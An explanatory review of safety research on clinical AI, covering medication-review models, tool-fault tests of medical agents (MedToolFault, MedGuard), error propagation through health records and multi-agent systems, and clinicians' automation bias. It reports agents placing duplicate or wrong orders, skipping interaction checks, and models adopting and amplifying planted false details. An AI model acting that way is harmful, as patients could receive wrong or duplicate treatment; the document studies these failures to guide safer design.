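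Conventional software can also miss risks and raise false alarms. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026), a hospital's existing system found 67.6 percent of the prescription risks, but nearly half its alerts were false. A senior pharmacist working from memory found 45.9 percent and raised no false alarms. A language model with access to a drug knowledge base found 70.3 percent. The same pharmacist produced the reference answers using the same knowledge base, which probably favoured the model.

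In the most realistic of these tests, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had the open model gpt-oss-120b review the records of 277 patients in the English National Health Service. An expert clinician graded its output. The model raised a concern for all 206 patients who had a problem, but its account of the problems and its proposed actions were both fully correct for only 130 of the 277. Even that figure may be too high, because the clinician saw the model's output while judging each case.

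Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors, such as the claim that a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate contained clopidogrel. More often, the model applied a rule without considering the patient's circumstances, or acted before finding out enough. For one patient on methotrexate and an anti-inflammatory painkiller, it correctly identified the interaction but advised withholding the methotrexate, which could have caused a serious disease to relapse. The clinician thought it should have recommended asking the specialist. The model could not request more information, and the records contained only coded data, without letters or notes. Normand and colleagues suggest letting such systems use tool calls to look up missing information.

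### Agents that query drug databases

An agent with access to drug databases does not always use them. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), agents that dealt with patients often completed requests without checking them against the patient's other medicines. Such an agent might fail to warn someone taking a common type of antidepressant about a cough medicine that can interact dangerously with it. *RxEval* (2026) also found that leading models sometimes overlooked allergies documented in the chart when choosing drugs.

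*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) describes DrugClaw, a system that deals with several of the ways a lookup can fail. It can query 57 sources, including official drug labels and reports of side effects. Before a search, it converts drug names to a common form, so that "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" lead to the same entry. It also tracks whether each source is working, partly working or unreachable, and its planner leaves out sources that cannot run. If the sources contain no evidence, the system should decline to answer instead of making something up.

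Wang and colleagues tested DrugClaw on 3,772 questions, and it scored higher than five other systems on accuracy and citation quality. But a language model wrote the questions from the same databases that DrugClaw searches, and pharmacists did not review the full set. The questions also cover drugs rather than individual patients. DrugClaw might explain well how trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole affects warfarin, but to use that explanation, someone would first have to know that the patient takes warfarin.

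### MedToolFault

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) points out that most tests of tool use assume that tools respond correctly and on time. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into the tools. They adapted the 300 tasks of MedAgentBench and used 255 for testing, 60 of which require a change to the record. Unlike MedAgentBench, MedToolFault carries out the agent's orders and then inspects the record.

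The study planned 806 runs with faults for each model, divided among six classes.

| Fault class | What happens | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | The server rejects the search term "patient", though its public description lists "subject" | 152 |
| Transient failure | The server returns a temporary error | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | The agent receives an outdated result | 71 |
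| Patient mismatch | The response contains another patient's results | 104 |
| Provenance conflict | A preliminary value from a temporary copy conflicts with the official record | 104 |
| Ambiguous write | The agent submits an order and gets no confirmation | 120 |

A run is a *safe success* if the agent's answer is correct, the record contains every required change, and the agent has made no forbidden change. An *unsafe state* is any forbidden change, such as a duplicate or unnecessary order, or an order with the wrong contents or for the wrong patient. An agent that never places a required order fails the task but does not create an unsafe state, even though the omission could harm a real patient. A low count of unsafe states may therefore just mean that the agent did very little.

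Zhan and colleagues tested nine configurations of eight small open models, one of which ran in two modes. To separate the effect of the faults from failures that would have happened anyway, they looked at the tasks that each configuration had solved with working tools. With faults, the agents failed 32.2 to 67.8 percent of runs on those tasks. The figures include runs in which the agent never reached the planned fault. They do not estimate failure rates in a hospital, because the researchers decided how often each fault would occur.

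The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, and a hospital might well use a much stronger one. However, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* concludes that scale does not provide fault tolerance, so a larger model may not solve the problem.

The failure rates also do not show whether an agent ignored a warning or never saw one. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even if evidence contradicting the fault appeared in only one. In MedToolFault, the official record remained available during the faults that returned wrong data, so an agent that checked it could have recovered.

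### When an order times out

The ambiguous write is the hardest of these faults because the agent cannot choose the right response from the error message alone. If an agent submits an order for 40 milliequivalents of potassium and the connection times out, it gets the same message whether the order never arrived or the server stored it and only the confirmation was lost.

If the server stored the order, a retry creates a duplicate, and the patient could receive 80 milliequivalents of potassium. If the order never arrived, not retrying leaves the patient without it. MedToolFault includes 60 runs of each kind. In the runs where the server had stored the order, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode created duplicates in 51 of 60 when given a simple rule to retry after an error. Without the rule, it created five.

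The natural solution is to check the record before retrying. A server can also prevent duplicates by checking for a matching entry before it stores a new one. FHIR defines an optional feature for this, called conditional create, but an agent cannot rely on it being available at every hospital.

### MedGuard

MedGuard, software from the same study, sits between an agent and its tools and does this checking automatically. When the agent reads data, MedGuard repairs outdated search terms, retries temporary errors and fetches any remaining pages of results. It also compares the response with the official record and checks that the results belong to the right patient and are final.

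Before the agent creates an order, MedGuard searches the record for equivalent orders. If the request times out, MedGuard searches again. One new matching order means the write succeeded, so MedGuard does not repeat it. If there is no new match, MedGuard retries the write once. If it finds several matches or the search fails, it treats the outcome as unknown.

On the tasks each configuration had solved without faults, MedGuard raised the rate of safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. It also prevented every duplicate in the 60 runs where the server had stored the order but the confirmation was lost. Instructions alone were much less effective. GPT-OSS-20B, which Zhan and colleagues added in later tests, had a safe success rate of 69.4 percent with a checklist of what to verify, 70.0 percent without the checklist, and 92.2 percent with MedGuard.

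But more successes did not always mean fewer unsafe states. The table compares five models with and without MedGuard. The success rates cover all 806 runs with faults, including runs on tasks the models could not solve anyway. The unsafe states come from the 202 of these 806 runs that required an action.

| Model | Safe success without MedGuard | Safe success with MedGuard | Unsafe states without MedGuard | Unsafe states with MedGuard |
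|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |

Unsafe states also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. One plausible explanation is that MedGuard helps weak models get as far as placing an order, but they then place the wrong one. MedGuard checks whether an order reached the record but doesn't check whether the patient needs it.

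MedGuard can also prevent an agent from finishing its work. On a set of additional tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's safe successes under faults fell from 481 to 297 out of 732 when MedGuard was on, while its unsafe states fell from 12 to zero. The traces suggest that safe successes fell because MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed, so the agent kept repeating invalid requests and never placed the orders. A hospital that counted only unsafe states would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in safe successes.

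MedGuard's handling of timeouts assumes that a stored order is visible at once and that nobody else is writing to the record. Zhan and colleagues tested what happens when each assumption is false. When they temporarily hid a stored order from MedGuard's search, all four models they tried failed all 60 runs. MedGuard's rule in that situation is to send the order again, which creates a duplicate. When another program added an equivalent order at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with MedGuard, up from 3 without it.

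Either situation could occur in a hospital, where a new entry may take time to appear in every copy of the record and several people may be working on the same patient. Zhan and colleagues propose that tools explicitly report such outcomes as unresolved, but they have not tested whether agents would then handle these outcomes safely.

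## How one mistake spreads through the record

Error propagation happens when a mistake passes from one step, document or system into later ones, where it is treated as fact. A false sentence in a signed note is harder to notice than a duplicate order. The duplicate shows up in the list of orders, where a nurse or pharmacist may notice it, but people who open the chart later use the note to find out what is true.

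An error can spread through the record even when every later step is sound. An agent that reads a false allergy in the chart and avoids the drug has reasoned correctly from a false premise, so testing its reasoning would not reveal the error. This differs from the way small risks compound in a long task, where each step is a new chance to go wrong.

Two notes can also contain the same error by coincidence. Two AI note-takers might each mishear "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, as "hydralazine", a blood pressure drug. Correcting the first note would not have prevented the second error, as it would have if the second note had copied the drug name from the first. When two notes agree, the second adds evidence only if it was not copied from the first.

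A later document can depend on an error without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that work together on general tasks, counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its conclusion would not hold without that claim, even if the agent never states it. Similarly, an order for a substitute antibiotic may depend on a false penicillin allergy without mentioning penicillin. Someone who searched the chart for "penicillin" and corrected every result would miss the order.

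### From a remark to an operation

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old man sees his doctor about a worn-out knee and brings his wife. When the doctor asks about allergies, the patient says he has none, but his wife mentions that penicillin gives her hives. An AI note-taker, which drafts the note from a recording of the visit, attributes her remark to him and writes "Allergies: penicillin (hives)". The doctor checks the part about the knee and signs the note.

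Once a doctor signs the note, a sentence that a program inferred from a conversation becomes the doctor's statement about the patient. If the clinic deletes its recordings, later readers cannot check that sentence against the conversation.

A nurse, or an agent with permission, copies the allergy from the signed note into the allergy list and the problem list (the running list of a patient's conditions). Each entry has a code and a date but no link to the conversation. Drug-checking software then warns against penicillin, and each warning gives clinicians another reason to believe the allergy is real.

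Before the next visit, another model summarizes the chart. It finds the allergy in the note and in both lists and writes "known penicillin allergy". The three entries seem to corroborate each other, but all come from one remark. The doctor's referral letter to a surgeon repeats the phrase. The surgeon works at another hospital, cannot open the original note, and would normally have good reason to trust a colleague's letter.

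At the hospital, a nurse reads the letter and asks, "You're allergic to penicillin?" The patient may say yes because his doctors keep telling him he is. The surgical team then avoids cefazolin, a common antibiotic for knee replacements, because it is related to penicillin. The substitute may be less effective at preventing infection.

Even if the patient objects and the nurse deletes the allergy from the hospital's list, the clinic's note and the referral letter still contain it. The next AI summary that draws on either document can bring it back.

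An omission is even harder for a reviewer to catch than a false statement. If the note-taker leaves out the patient's mention of chest pain when climbing stairs, no later document contains a false sentence for the reviewer to find. A summary cannot restore a symptom that is missing from all its sources, and a reader may take a long, detailed history that doesn't mention chest pain to mean that the patient had none.

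An error can also begin when a note records a suspicion as a diagnosis. For example, a doctor wants to rule out heart failure, but the note lists it as a diagnosis. Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, call this diagnostic overcall. The suspicion was reasonable, so the entry looks plausible beside the patient's symptoms.

### What people have seen in working hospitals

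Clinicians were copying text from one note to the next long before AI drafting, often by opening the previous day's note and editing it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier work that studied where the text of progress notes comes from and reviewed safer ways to copy and paste. Copying carries false statements forward along with true ones, and the new note's date makes an old statement look recently checked.

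AI note-takers have also put false statements into real notes. At a National Academies workshop in April 2026, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They had decided to stop the drug, but the AI note-taker wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Her account does not cover any later effects of this error. Yazdany also listed omissions, medication errors and remarks attributed to the wrong speaker among the remaining safety problems.

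In *AI in Clinical Practice* (2026), John Lee, an emergency physician and health IT consultant, told the same workshop that an error in an AI-written note goes on to reach the problem list, then a patient registry and the hospital's analytics database. When an AI next summarizes the record, it draws on the earlier notes and treats the error as confirmed, which Lee calls "laundered history". His example was a symptom left out of a note that a physician signs in five seconds. Lee's account is plausible, but he presented no data on how often any of this happens.

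Researchers have observed AI note-takers writing false entries and clinicians copying old text into new notes in working hospitals. The later steps, from a false AI-written note to the problem list, the next summary, the referral and a treatment decision, are inferences from how the systems work and from tests outside hospitals. None of this research followed a single AI error through every step.

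### What models do with a false note

Researchers can more easily test whether a second model would catch the first one's error, because they can plant the error themselves. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) created 300 simulated patient descriptions, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, sign or medical condition. Physicians validated the descriptions. The researchers gave them to six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

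Failure rates ranged from 50 to 82 percent across models, with a mean of 66 percent. A prompt designed to prevent such errors lowered the mean to 44 percent. The best model, GPT-4o, improved from 53 to 23 percent. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly help. It makes a model's output less random, but the model can still consistently accept the false detail.

The same group later repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of that study, gives GPT-5's failure rate as 65 percent by default and 7.67 percent with the preventive prompt. If the vendor copied the figures correctly, GPT-5 was no safer than GPT-4o by default, but the preventive prompt worked much better on it.

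A review of such experiments, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, classifies the 2025 study as not mimicking real-world use because the researchers deliberately misrepresented facts. The true rate for ordinary chart errors could be lower or higher. A model with good medical knowledge might recognize a made-up test because no textbook mentions it. But penicillin allergies are common, and the model could not work out from textbook knowledge that this man does not have one.

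How often a model accepts false information also depends on the type of document it appears in. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study by Omar's group in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The researchers put fabricated medical information into hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts, and ran 3.4 million prompts on 20 models, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The models accepted the false information about 32 percent of the time overall and almost 47 percent of the time when it appeared in realistic discharge notes, as Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reported. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reported that discharge notes misled the models more often than social media did.

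HIT Consultant (2026) quotes Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, as saying that what matters to the models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". This makes them poorly suited to reading AI-written notes, which are usually fluent and in the expected format. HIT Consultant infers that a summarizer might amplify an earlier AI's error instead of catching it. The experiment only partly supports this inference, because its errors came from researchers and included false medical advice, which a model can check against general knowledge.

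Liu and Nguyen added AI-generated summaries to medical records and had models use the records to write an account of the patient's hospital stay. The accounts were modestly but consistently worse than those based on records with the same amount of copied-forward or templated text added, so length cannot explain the difference. This result alone does not show how often a specific error, such as a false allergy, survives into the next document.

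### Errors passed between agents

A model that reads a chart usually has at least some of the original notes, but a later agent in a chain may rely mostly on what an earlier one wrote. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), Zhu, Gu and colleagues studied systems where several models play medical specialists, discuss a case and settle on an answer. Their method, MedAgentAudit, uses another AI system to look for failures at each step without changing the discussion. They applied it to 14,400 runs of six multi-agent systems on medical questions, some with images.

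In 16.63 percent of cases, an agent reported a finding that the source did not support. These errors usually appeared at the first reading and often persisted. One agent, looking at a pathology image, chose the right answer but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp and described an operation in progress. The other agents built on this description, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer. A reviewer who checked only the first agent's answer would have approved it, because the error was in the description.

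Discussion among the agents rarely worked as a check. In 98.42 percent of cases, agents at some point repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. Repeating a correct view is harmless but adds no second opinion. When one agent combined the others' views, it accepted a claim because of the speaker's role, such as "radiologist", in 35.30 percent of first-round syntheses and 68.75 percent of third-round ones. Some of the rise may come from which cases and systems reach a third round, since one of the six systems combined views only once and had a low rate.

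The percentages are approximate. When medical experts checked 200 failures that the AI auditor had flagged and 200 instances it had passed, they rejected 48 of the flags and found six missed failures. The test questions lack the long histories of real patients, and Zhu and colleagues did not study agents connected to an EHR. But their explanation would apply to such agents too. When a claim moves from one agent to the next, its origin becomes harder to see, and the later agent may respond to the discussion instead of the patient's data.

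Repetition may make a false claim more harmful. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a simulated doctor questioned a simulated patient and consulted a simulated specialist. Another agent interrupted with wrong suggestions when the diagnosis was unstable. The simulated doctor reached the right diagnosis in 44 percent of cases after one wrong suggestion and 36 percent after three. The evidence is weak because the samples were small. A related test in the same study used 25 cases, so an eight-point difference there would be two patients.

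Both of those studies are clinical, though neither used a live record. Three studies from 2026 concern agents in general, and their results do not all agree. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 experiments with chains of models across ten subjects. Each agent received the original question and the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed unsupported claims but lost some correct information.

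Later agents can therefore correct errors as well as spread them. The topics were general knowledge, so each model could use what it knew to correct the one before. General knowledge can't show that the penicillin allergy is false, so a later agent would have to find a contradictory entry, such as a past penicillin prescription that caused no reaction, or ask the patient.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether individual agents reject, revise or adopt an error that reaches them. By measuring these responses one agent at a time, the researchers could predict fairly well which arrangements of agents would be most sensitive to errors. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured sensitivity, against 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. When they gave retrieved evidence to the agent their method identified as weak, accuracy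 was on average 19 percentage points higher than with no retrieval. If clinical systems behave similarly, a hospital could test each handoff separately and add a check against the source where errors get through most often.

### When copies outnumber corrections

Whether an error spreads or dies out depends on how often people and programs copy it and how often someone corrects a copy. In a simple model, which does not estimate the rates in any hospital, each document with the error leads to *k* later documents that copy it, and readers correct a share *c* of those copies before anyone copies them again. One false document then leaves *k*(1−*c*) uncorrected copies in the next round. After *n* rounds, the expected number of new uncorrected copies is [*k*(1−*c*)]ⁿ, so the error spreads if *k*(1−*c*) exceeds 1.

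With *k* = 3 and *c* = 0.6, each false document leaves an average of 1.2 uncorrected copies, and the tenth round adds about six. With *c* = 0.7, each leaves 0.9, and the tenth round adds about a third of a copy. The error then dies out, but only after producing an average of nine uncorrected copies, any of which might reach a surgeon.

The share that readers must correct rises with the number of copies. It is two thirds at *k* = 3 and 80 percent at *k* = 5. A hospital that starts generating summaries, referral letters and registry entries automatically may raise *k* without noticing, and the level of checking that was once enough to contain errors may no longer be enough.

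Xie and colleagues derived a similar condition for groups of agents. An error spreads at first if its probability of passing between two agents, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, exceeds the rate at which agents recover from it. In experiments with a planted error, the fitted recovery rate was at most 2.5 percent per round, and 82 to 100 percent of agents ended up adopting the error. Software that traced each claim's origin and intervened when needed kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. The experiments used general tasks, so they did not include a patient who could correct an error such as a wrongly recorded allergy.

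A real record is less regular than either model. If several documents draw on one allergy list, a single error there can produce many false copies unless someone corrects it first. The correction rate may also fall as copies accumulate, because a reader who finds the same allergy in five places has less reason to doubt it.

None of these studies measured *k* or *c* in a hospital. A hospital could estimate them by searching other documents for surviving copies of entries that clinicians eventually corrected. The estimate of *c* would probably be too high, because the sample would include only errors that somebody had noticed.

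## Automation bias: definition, measurement and experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, including when the output is wrong. It matters for clinical records because an error that has been copied disappears only if readers correct enough of the copies, and people seldom correct what they have not checked. Researchers usually measure the bias by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. The results range from about two harmful decisions in a thousand to wrong answers in four cases out of five, partly because the experiments count different things.

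### Bias, complacency, anchoring and trust

A commission error means acting on wrong advice from the system. The doctor of the woman whose warfarin appeared only in a letter would make one if she read the letter but still signed the antibiotic order because the agent had written "no interactions". An omission error means failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The doctor would make one if she normally ordered an INR after starting such an antibiotic but forgot this time because no reminder appeared. Researchers saw both kinds of error in aviation before they studied them in medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes discounting information that contradicts the automated output in its definition of automation bias.

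Complacency is a lapse in monitoring. After months of correct drafts, a doctor may stop opening the chart before signing, and she is complacent even on days when every draft is right. Automation bias appears in the decision, and it can affect even a doctor who looks carefully. She can open the chart, see a result that contradicts the draft and still give the draft more weight than the result.

Anchoring is the pull of an early number or opinion on a later judgement, whoever supplied it. Researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

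weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20 percent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Moving halfway is sensible when the two estimates are independent and of similar quality. People usually move less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice on average.

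A system that is usually right also deserves some trust. Suppose a drug checker is correct on 95 of 100 prescriptions and a pharmacist working from memory is correct on 80. If she has no time to look anything up, following the checker every time will reduce her errors from 20 to five. Those five errors alone do not show automation bias, but it would be bias if she followed the checker when the package insert in front of her contradicted it.

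Physicians can also defer to wrong advice when they believe it comes from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Two reliance rates

Average accuracy combines the errors that advice corrects with the errors it causes. To measure them separately, researchers record each clinician's answer before and after the advice, then calculate one rate for errors corrected and another for errors caused.

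The adoption rate is how often a clinician who was wrong at first switches to the correct answer when the advice is correct. The resistance rate is how often a clinician who was right at first keeps the correct answer when the advice is wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formal definitions from Schemmer and colleagues, who call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

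Good use of advice requires both a high adoption rate and a high resistance rate. A clinician who follows every suggestion has an adoption rate of 100 percent but a resistance rate of zero, and one who ignores every suggestion has the reverse.

In an invented example, doctors working without help correctly diagnose 70 of 100 patients. A diagnostic tool is right about 20 of the 30 patients they misdiagnose and wrong about 10 of the 70 they diagnose correctly. The hospital first displays the tool's suggestions as a plain list, then as confident paragraphs. The doctors' answers for patients outside these groups of 20 and 10 stay the same.

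| | Plain list | Confident paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers changed to match correct advice | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Patients diagnosed correctly | 77 | 80 |

With the paragraphs, the resistance rate falls from 90 to 40 percent, and six patients instead of one get a wrong diagnosis when their doctor alone would have been right. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would miss this and prefer the paragraphs. Whether they are worth using depends on how serious the errors are, since six missed heart attacks would outweigh eight more correctly identified rashes.

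*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in an experiment where the AI's advice was correct in 75 percent of trials. Participants were more willing to follow the AI with one version of the interface than with another, but no better at recognizing its mistakes. With the first version, they followed 77.4 percent of the correct advice and overrode 35.4 percent of the wrong advice. With the other, they followed 67.8 percent of the correct advice and overrode 43.8 percent of the wrong advice. The overall share of appropriate responses was still higher with the first version, at about 67 percent against 62, because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

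Physicians can fall well short of 100 percent on both adoption and resistance at once. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured an adoption rate of 64.3 percent and a resistance rate of 64.6 percent among physicians using a tool that cites its sources.

People can lose the benefit of a good tool when their adoption rate is low. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Their median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test this explanation.

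### From prescribing alerts to mammograms

The older medical research mostly concerned decision-support software that predates language models. In a 2012 review, Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias by counting the cases in which a clinician gives up a correct judgement after wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues report that the review found rates of 6 to 11 percent across several medical fields. They also cite a pooled estimate, from a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, that faulty decision support raises the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26 percent. If that is a relative increase, an error rate of 20 percent would rise to about 25 percent.

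Lyell's group also ran experiments on electronic prescribing, which is closer than diagnosis to the review of an agent's staged orders. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease consultations, the main result was that erroneous alerts led to more prescribing errors overall. A false alert can put a doctor off a suitable drug, and she may think a dangerous drug is safe if the software fails to flag it.

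Sánchez considers a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

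| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table compares readings made with wrong advice to readings made with correct advice, not to unaided readings. Some of the gap may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. The readers also had reason to trust the product, which had just been right ten times in a row. Sánchez adds that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced readers, but not how often it does so in routine screening.

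Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomized study to test whether explanations help. Clinicians diagnosed written cases with recommendations from a systematically biased AI, and their accuracy fell. Some also saw visual explanations of the recommendations, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026), these did not eliminate the harm. Such an explanation can help only if the clinician can tell from it that the model relied on the wrong evidence.

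These experiments provide little evidence about omission errors. An eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the English National Health Service measured them more directly. The readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71 percent of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark when they read without it, but only 39 percent when they read with it. The images were the same, so the missing mark must have affected how the readers searched or what they concluded. Sánchez treats the result as preliminary because the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. For a clinician working with an agent, the equivalent risk would be missing a problem because the chart summary did not flag it.

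### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that resembles the way a doctor might consult a chatbot. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional reference sources or both.

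The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unmodified and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians, who didn't know which advice each participant had received, graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians with unmodified advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

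These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If they cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice was the same, the entire difference comes from the other three, where it would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

All the physicians in the trial had received the training, so the results do not show that it was useless. As Sánchez points out, only a comparison with untrained physicians could show how much it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

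Another simulation, with 223 health professionals, did have a baseline. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below it. They also write that correct recommendations raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. That figure is more likely an odds ratio, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

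### Residents and risk estimates

Knowledge of the subject may protect clinicians better than general knowledge of AI does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 fictional breast cases. The residents read written reports without images. Each report came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. In half of the 300 evaluations, the estimate was deliberately wrong by at least 33 percentage points.

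Ten of the residents were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They recommended the right management in 90.7 percent of cases when the estimate was correct and 89.3 percent when it was wrong. For the ten residents in earlier years, the share fell from 77.3 to 45.3 percent. In the cancer cases, where a wrong estimate was falsely reassuring, the share fell from 92 to 48 percent.

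On a scale of one to five, the junior residents' median confidence in the AI was 4 for correct estimates and 3 for wrong ones, so they had some doubts about the wrong estimates but often did not act on them. The senior residents' median was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones.

This study had no arm without AI either. The reports described the findings in words, which removed the hardest part of reading a scan and may have made it easy for a trained resident to notice that an estimate did not fit. Each group had ten people, and all the seniors had done the rotation, so the study cannot separate the effect of the rotation from the effect of extra years of practice.

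### Thirty-eight harmful reversals

Rosbach and colleagues recorded each participant's answers with and without AI, which allowed them to count reversals. The 28 participants were pathology experts, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's predictions. The predictions came from a real system and included its actual errors. They were highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

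The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the sample above or below 25 percent, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist overestimates the share and sends a sample with too few tumour cells, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold that matters for testing. The change corrected an error in 29 of these and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. When they had no time limit, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with the AI.

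Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, which is the 38 times an expert reversed a correct judgment after wrong AI advice, divided by all 560 assessments. Many of the 560 are assessments in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the rate is not the share of wrong advice that the experts followed. If the expert had been right and the AI wrong in 100 assessments, 38 reversals would mean a resistance rate of 62 percent. With 200 such assessments, the rate would be 81 percent.

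Some of the 38 reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 23 percent one day might estimate 27 percent two weeks later without any advice. A control group that repeated the task unaided would have shown how often this happens.

A lung pathology trial suggests that such changes are common. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compares pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI across 5,264 assisted readings. In 477 of them, the pathologist was right with the AI and wrong without it. In 32, the reverse was true, but only 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI prediction. The other 20 may have had different causes, including ordinary variation between readings.

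The 12 harmful adoptions in that trial made up 0.2 percent of all assisted readings but 10 percent of the 120 readings in which the AI was wrong.

### Why the estimates differ so much

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Answer without AI recorded | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | No | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
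| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 50% in one group | No | Average score, with and without flawed advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 50% | No | Correct plans when the estimate was wrong |
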